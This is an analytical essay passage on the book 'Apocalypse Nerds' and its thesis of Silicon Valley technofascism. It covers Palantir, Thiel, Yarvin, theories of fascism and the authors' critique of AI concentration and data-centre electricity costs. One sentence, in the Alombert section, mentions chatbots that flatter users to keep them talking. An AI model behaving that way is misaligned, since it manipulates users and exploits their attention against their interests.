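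The danger of dependence is real, but Tesquet stretches some of his evidence. He says a Reddit user asked Thiel whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, and Thiel replied that the CIA was a subsidiary of Palantir. The word in English was "front", and Thiel was joking. Tesquet also reads a grand ambition into the name of one Palantir tool, Ontology, but programmers have long used that word for any formal description of categories and the links between them. The New York police, his example of a trapped customer, left Palantir in 2017 for a system built on IBM products.

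A bigger difficulty is that the White House decides how many people ICE should deport, while Palantir makes the work faster. This fits Hadjadji's claim that the technofascists want to keep the repressive part of the state and privatise it. It is weaker support for Tesquet's claim that the company wants to become the state, since the government is getting stronger and could, at some cost, hire another company.

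### Why call it fascism?

Verdier told Hadjadji and Tesquet that he meets people who won't open the book because the word "fascism" on the cover makes them expect a militant tract. Hadjadji answered that the French leave fascism to historians and confine it to the twentieth century. She and Tesquet follow theories in which fascism is a process as well as a regime, and can start again in new forms when conditions allow. She counts "carbofascism", the drive to extract all the remaining oil whatever the harm, as another of these forms. Tesquet agreed with her but thought it healthy for people to argue about the word.

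Like Hadjadji and Tesquet, the philosopher Alberto Toscano defends using the category of fascism today, in Contretemps' *Contre le fascisme tardif*. Robert Paxton, an American historian of fascism, long resisted applying it to Trump but changed his mind after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Paxton describes fascism as a five-stage process in which a movement forms, takes root in politics, gains power, uses it, and then either radicalises or decays.

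But if fascism is a process, a writer can explain away any missing feature by saying it hasn't appeared yet. Paxton's stages help because a reader can check them. Trump's movement has clearly taken root and won power. The technologists have no party or mass following of their own, and they reached the government through Trump's movement.

Hadjadji and Tesquet also borrow from Roger Griffin, a British historian who defines fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism". Palingenesis means rebirth, here of a nation that must first purge itself. Tesquet sees the same longing in transhumanists, who want technology to free people from biological limits, including death, and in the most reactionary part of the religious right. But he leaves out the nationalism in Griffin's definition. Although Trump promises to restore a nation, Srinivasan wants to make nations optional, and people who hope to live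 forever mostly want rebirth for themselves. Many religions and revolutions have also promised rebirth, so that promise alone can't identify fascism.

Griffin said in 2015 that Trump would not technically be a fascist unless he called for a new order in place of America's democratic institutions. Yarvin does call for one, so on that point at least he meets Griffin's test better than Trump did then. The word doesn't come only from the left. According to The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'*, Yarvin told Politico that the vice-president had greeted him with those words at a party, though Yarvin wasn't sure how Vance meant it.

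Franz Neumann is more useful to them. In *Behemoth* (1942), this German lawyer in exile described Nazi Germany as four rival powers: the party, the army, the civil service and big business. Tesquet says Hitler's job was to keep them working side by side, and he sees Trump's circle similarly, as factions that each try to harness what Yarvin calls the president's "monarchical energy". Jean-Louis Missika, the other interviewer, objected that this is true of all power. He has a point, since most governments contain rivals. But Neumann also doubted whether Nazi Germany was still a state at all, because the rival groups struck their bargains with no common law above them. Hadjadji and Tesquet don't use this argument in the interview, but it would help them answer the objection that fascists love the state and these people want to gut it.

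### An alliance between the machine and God

Transhumanists and evangelical Christians make a surprising coalition. Hadjadji says that transhumanists cannot bear that bodies wear out, and dream of uploading brains to machines and settling other planets. Christians already have a promise of eternal life that doesn't require a machine. Tesquet says this is why the technologists got a cool welcome at a recent conference of American national conservatives.

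Hadjadji and Tesquet think shared enemies hold the coalition together: democratic institutions, international law, immigrants and the left. Vance moves between the two camps, and some investors combine their language. Tesquet cites Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz, who he says presents venture capital as a way to bring about the kingdom of God. He compares her to the Baptist oilmen of Texas, who felt they were doing God's will while they got rich.

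Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor make a similar case in *End Times Fascism*. *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps* (Guillaud, 2026) presents the book as a study of converging apocalyptic fanaticisms. *Traitors to the Earth*, an Organizing My Thoughts interview about the book, applies the term "end times fascism" to politicians and billionaires who share a religious or half-religious belief that the world is about to end.

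Durand Folco cites Hadjadji and Tesquet with approval but disagrees with them about what holds the coalition together. He argues that it couldn't exist without a common vision or story, and he identifies two complementary ideologies, Trump's paleoconservatism and Silicon Valley's "neoreactionary accelerationism". Hadjadji and Tesquet say the coalition shares enemies but no principles. Their account better explains the coolness at the conference, and it implies that the coalition could break up once it has beaten those enemies. Durand Folco acknowledges that his essay is an interpretation of texts, without fieldwork, so it can't settle the matter.

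### A handful of believers

Missika's main objection was that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley. He said other executives came to support Trump for practical reasons and would adapt just as easily to the Democrats. Tesquet largely agreed. He said Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and other nationalists distrust the technology bosses because, having changed sides once, they may do so again. The nationalists regard Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as paying tribute, and Thiel and David Sacks, who then ran crypto and AI policy for Trump, as true allies.

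Adrian Daub, a professor at Stanford, supports Missika's view. In Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), he says that a small class of billionaires has radicalised while the technology world as a whole has not. He attributes their radicalisation to a backlash against social pressures after the pandemic and against demands for accountability such as the MeToo movement.

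A few committed people with enough money can do a great deal, so being a minority doesn't rule the thesis out. But it makes the book's subtitle, "How the techno-fascists took power", hard to defend. Thiel's side has gained contracts, appointments and a vice-president, JD Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel funded. Yet Trump, whom voters elected, can dismiss any of these officials except Vance.

Nobody knows how far the ideas have spread beyond these men. Boussac raises this about Miranda's book, and it also applies to *Apocalypse Nerds*. She cites *Suburban Warriors*, in which the historian Lisa McGirr showed that conservative ideas changed American politics once they had become part of everyday life in the suburbs. No one has done a similar study of Yarvin's readers. When Thiel spoke at the Institut de France in January 2026, some journalists called his speech "technofascist", and Boussac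 asks what the adjective means and how much weight a financier should have in the history of ideas.

Hadjadji and Tesquet would probably answer her differently. Tesquet takes the beliefs seriously and suggests reading Thiel's investments as a political manifesto, from uranium enrichment to the bunker he says Thiel has built in New Zealand. (Thiel did plan a lodge there, partly under a hillside, but the local council refused permission in 2022.) Hadjadji's "more Marxist" reading treats the ideology as a veil over financial interests. Verdier objected that the ideology still mobilises masses of people, which bears on whether the word "fascism" is justified. If Thiel's talk of the Antichrist is mostly cover for selling software, "oligarch" would describe him well enough. Calling him a fascist makes more sense if he means what he says, which is closer to Tesquet's view.

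A critic further to the left thinks even Hadjadji pays too much attention to individuals. Points d'ancrage's *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025), a blog essay on her book and an earlier one by Prévost, argues that Musk and Thiel are products of a capitalism that turns everything into units it can compute and exchange, and that denouncing them lets more polite capitalists pose as the reasonable alternative. The warning is fair, since banks and insurers also profile their customers by algorithm. But a theory that leaves out individuals has trouble explaining why Texas has someone like Thiel close to power and Denmark doesn't, when digital capitalism is much the same in both.

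### What other writers have done with the word

Some French writers prefer a different term. According to Citéphilo's *Cyberpunk. le nouveau système totalitaire*, the political scientist Asma Mhalla thinks much of the present is unlike the 1920s and 1930s, and wonders whether we have already passed the stage of technofascism. The summary of her book in the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense describes a "fascisme-simulacre", an imitation of fascism that signals a deeper upheaval, a hybrid regime in which the state steps back in order to control more. In *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, the artist Grégory Chatonsky worries that some critics of technofascism end up condemning technology in general when they should be studying particular arrangements of power.

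The sociologist Irénée Régnauld shares that concern, and told Lefèvre (2026), in *La technologie n’est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, that technology is not fascist by nature. His own book, *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique), came out in September 2026. He cites *Apocalypse Nerds* for the word, but argues that focusing on Musk and Thiel lets the French believe the problem is American. Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), which announces a filmed interview with him, names the French figures it means, including the billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin and the essayists Laurent Alexandre and Olivier Babeau.

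Miranda is less worried about France. He thinks its political culture has little room for libertarian ideas, and he finds Yarvin's followers there confined to a blog and a small publisher. He and Régnauld may be looking at different things. One of Régnauld's examples of the political climate in France is a 2024 speech by Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, who said "simplification" twenty-four times while promising to bring AI into the civil service. Régnauld sees this as a quiet way of privatising public services, and he may be right. But Attal is a centrist who wanted a cheaper administration, and very little of what Tesquet meant by authoritarian libertarianism applies to him.

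## What does she say about artificial intelligence?

Hadjadji looks at artificial intelligence (AI) much as she looked at Bitcoin, by asking who owns it, what it consumes and who pays. She says very little about what the systems can do. Her fullest statement comes near the end of the January 2026 interview, in a discussion of what she and Tesquet would do about the people they criticise. She says a handful of companies produce most AI and will leave behind ever larger data centres, limitless extraction of resources and privately owned infrastructure. She wants the left to resist them for these reasons and to give up the old hope, which she attributes to certain Marxists, that technology will set people free. She considers that hope obsolete under present conditions.

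She is right about the concentration, and cost is the main reason for it. To train a large model, developers run enormous amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well. Very few companies can afford this. Some of them, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also own many of the data centres (buildings full of computers) where models are trained, and rent them to competitors.

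Hadjadji wrote about artificial intelligence for the May 2026 issue of the French journal *L'Économie politique*. *Vertiges de l'IA*, the issue's editorial by Alves Da Costa, Péron and Welgryn, summarises her as warning that the extreme concentration of AI among "a few reactionary magnates" endangers democracy. "Reactionary" suits Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, but it suits the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic much less well. The word isn't really necessary to the argument, though, because if schools, hospitals and ministries come to depend on a few companies, that is a problem for a democracy whatever the owners believe.

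Hadjadji had earlier warned about state surveillance. In *France's Start-Up Nation Is a Neoliberal Hell* (The Nation, 2024), an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, she said France was the first European country to legalise algorithmic video surveillance, in which software watches camera footage and alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. Parliament had approved it ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics. Hadjadji said that someone who stayed on the ground too long, or jumped on a friend for joy, might set off an alert and be arrested. The second example goes too far, because the official list of events to detect included a person on the ground after a fall, a weapon, an abandoned object and a surge in a crowd, but nothing like jumping on a friend.

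Her larger worry was that the Games would set a precedent, and that facial recognition, which the Olympic law excluded, would come next. The worry about precedent was reasonable, since parliament voted in 2025 to extend the experiment, although the Constitutional Council struck out that clause on procedural grounds.

### Are the owners the problem, or the technology?

Henri Verdier, France's former ambassador for digital affairs, disagreed with Hadjadji about what to criticize when he interviewed her and Tesquet. He said he avoids a political analysis of AI itself and would rather focus on its owners, because the technology isn't the problem. Hadjadji answered that a handful of companies nevertheless make most of it. Verdier replied that this was his point, and that countries could have had open models, public research and public infrastructure instead.

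Hadjadji made an exception for researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and for attempts to build local AI, saying nobody is going to stop them. But because companies have captured the technology, she wants the left to oppose much more openly what she calls a system of organised predation, with its gigantic investments and political backing. She thinks the left has no doctrine on AI and puts up too easily with the way things are.

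Under Verdier's position, governments would pay for computing centres and publish models that anyone can download and run. Under Hadjadji's, they would refuse or restrict new data centres and stop helping the companies that build them. A government could do both, but the two policies would conflict over a large state-owned data centre. Verdier would presumably welcome it. Hadjadji could no longer object to privatisation, but the centre would need as much electricity and as many minerals as a private one. She didn't say in the interview which of these objections matters more to her.

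France has already tried something close to what Verdier describes. In 2022, about a thousand researchers released BLOOM, an open language model trained on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer run by the CNRS. The project showed that a public machine could produce a large model. But the company Hugging Face coordinated it, and a few months later ChatGPT drew far more users than BLOOM ever had. Keeping up would have taken much more public money, and probably the kind of data centre that Hadjadji wants people to resist.

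Public money also doesn't guarantee public control. Alves Da Costa and colleagues note that American companies build, or help to build, most of the large projects in France. The Cloud Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data from these companies even when they store it abroad. A data centre therefore isn't sovereign just because it is in France, which supports Verdier's attention to owners.

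*Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) returns to the question from a philosophical angle. Anne Alombert, a philosopher whom Verdier had recommended to Hadjadji and Tesquet, describes the technology as a *pharmakon*, Greek for a substance that can be a remedy or a poison. She thinks it becomes a poison when private companies take it over for profit at the population's expense, and that this is happening now. So far she agrees with Verdier, but she also calls the present industrial model of generative AI "intrinsically toxic", which is closer to Hadjadji's view. Alombert thinks a change of owner would help only if the new owner also built something different. Chatbots that flatter users to keep them talking would do the same harm if a ministry ran them.

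I find no sign that Hadjadji expects much from regulation.

 

In the same interview, one of the two journalists, apparently Hadjadji, says that the European Union's AI Act has been made almost harmless and that nobody uses it. The 2024 law bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. That judgment was a little early, because the European Commission wasn't due to gain the power to enforce the rules for large general-purpose models until August 2026.

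### Do data centres raise household bills?

Hadjadji says that when a data centre opens in the United States, the price of electricity goes up and households bear the cost. She had said much the same about Bitcoin mines in Texas. Her claim about data centres is true in a large part of the country, but not everywhere.

The best evidence for it comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. Every winning station receives the price of the most expensive one needed, so a modest rise in expected demand can raise the price paid to all of them. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. Suppliers pass the cost on to customers, including families who use no more electricity than before.

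PJM's independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of that second auction's total cost of $14.7 billion. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, an American think tank, estimated that the higher auction price added about $16 a month to a typical Ohio household's bill. The monitor counted data centres that PJM expected as well as those already running, so some households were paying for data centres that didn't exist yet. People hundreds of miles from any data centre also paid, so Hadjadji's description of a town whose bills explode when one opens is too local.

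Elsewhere, growing demand for electricity can lower prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that, after inflation, prices tended to rise less, or even fall, where demand grew most. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centres, and the real price of electricity fell. Much of a power bill covers poles, wires and other fixed costs, so if a grid has spare capacity, a big new customer shares those costs and everyone else can pay less. Once the power company has to build new lines and power stations, that saving may disappear.

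Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, shows how this could change. The state legislature's auditors reported in December 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs under existing rates. They also estimated that unrestrained growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

Regulators can change who pays. In July 2025, Ohio approved rules for the utility AEP that require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects households from paying for lines that a data centre requested but didn't need, though it doesn't stop new demand from pushing up auction prices. Companies can also generate their own power. La Tribune's *Big Tech's insatiable thirst for energy* (2026) considers this option alongside connecting to the local grid and putting data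 centres in orbit, and warns that all three could leave part of the population worse off. For example, a gas turbine beside a data centre may keep the neighbours' bills from rising, but its fumes pollute the air they breathe.

The argument about bills is harder to make in France. According to Alves Da Costa and colleagues, the country had nearly 350 data centres in early 2026 and aims to have 500 by 2030, with a capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Those 500 would use about 20 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at full power all year. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, so it has electricity to spare for now, although local lines may need costly work.

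Tesquet is more interested in what AI's demand for electricity reveals about investors. He links Peter Thiel's investment in uranium enrichment to a belief that small nuclear reactors, or even fusion, will supply AI with almost unlimited energy. He thinks the press focuses too much on Thiel's seminars on the Antichrist and too little on investments like this one.

### Artificial general intelligence and human extinction

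Hadjadji has made no known statement on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, or on the warnings that such a system might wipe out humanity. She also has made no known statement on longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority, or on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

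No article by her about them has been found, though she may have written one for a magazine or newsletter she has worked with. Synth is a plausible place, because its founder has covered synthetic media and AI since 2017, according to Nuits Sonores' *Gerald Holubowicz*. The Montreuil bookshop's gallery of nerds includes Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the extinction argument famous, but the bookshop drew up that list.

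The January interview comes closest to the subject of AI extinction warnings in its discussion of transhumanism and religion. Hadjadji treats the industry's grand talk as a cover for material interests, and she might say the same of extinction warnings, especially when they come from people who sell AI. But a company's financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and some academics with no AI company to promote give the same warnings.

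She might also agree with these academics about what to do. Trench Tech lists "the accelerationism of elites" among the dangers she and Tesquet discussed on the programme. People who fear extinction usually want to slow AI down too, and limits on large data centres are one way to do that.

### Two pages of proposals

Verdier, one of the interviewers, had one regret about *Apocalypse Nerds*: its calls to action, which offer a little hope, fill only the last two pages. He liked those pages, which are about local solidarity and empathy and mention the philosopher and psychoanalyst Cynthia Fleury, but he wondered whether they were enough for a geopolitical struggle.

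Hadjadji conceded that she and Tesquet could have been clearer about the need to fight over material things. She added that the left must reclaim the making of utopias from the technofascists, whose visions of the future "bewitch" everyone. Verdier said the left had hardly talked about technology since 1997, when the Socialist prime minister Lionel Jospin promised at Hourtin to bring France into the information society. He asked her, laughing, whether she wanted a left-wing accelerationism.

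She said she had read some left accelerationist writing with great scepticism, but agreed that the left had lost its ability to imagine utopias. Her partial agreement is awkward, because left accelerationists want to use automation to free people from work, which is very close to the hope of emancipation through technology that she had called obsolete a few minutes earlier. Missika suggested a simpler explanation for the left's difficulty: it had dreamed of the welfare state, built it, and now spends its time defending it. Hadjadji replied that someone needs to define post-capitalism and a practical way of getting there. She said a few people had begun, but didn't describe their plans.

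Local solidarity may matter more than Verdier thought, because a data centre needs land, a grid connection and usually a permit. Flanders (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt*, reports protests across the United States, where the number of data centres, now about 5,400, could grow by almost half by 2030. A company that meets resistance in one town can try another, so these protests will probably do more to move or delay projects than to stop the industry. Opponents in France may have fewer options, because the simplification bill that Alves Da Costa and colleagues describe would class data centres as projects of major interest. Developers could then avoid some environmental rules and some of the public consultation where residents could object.
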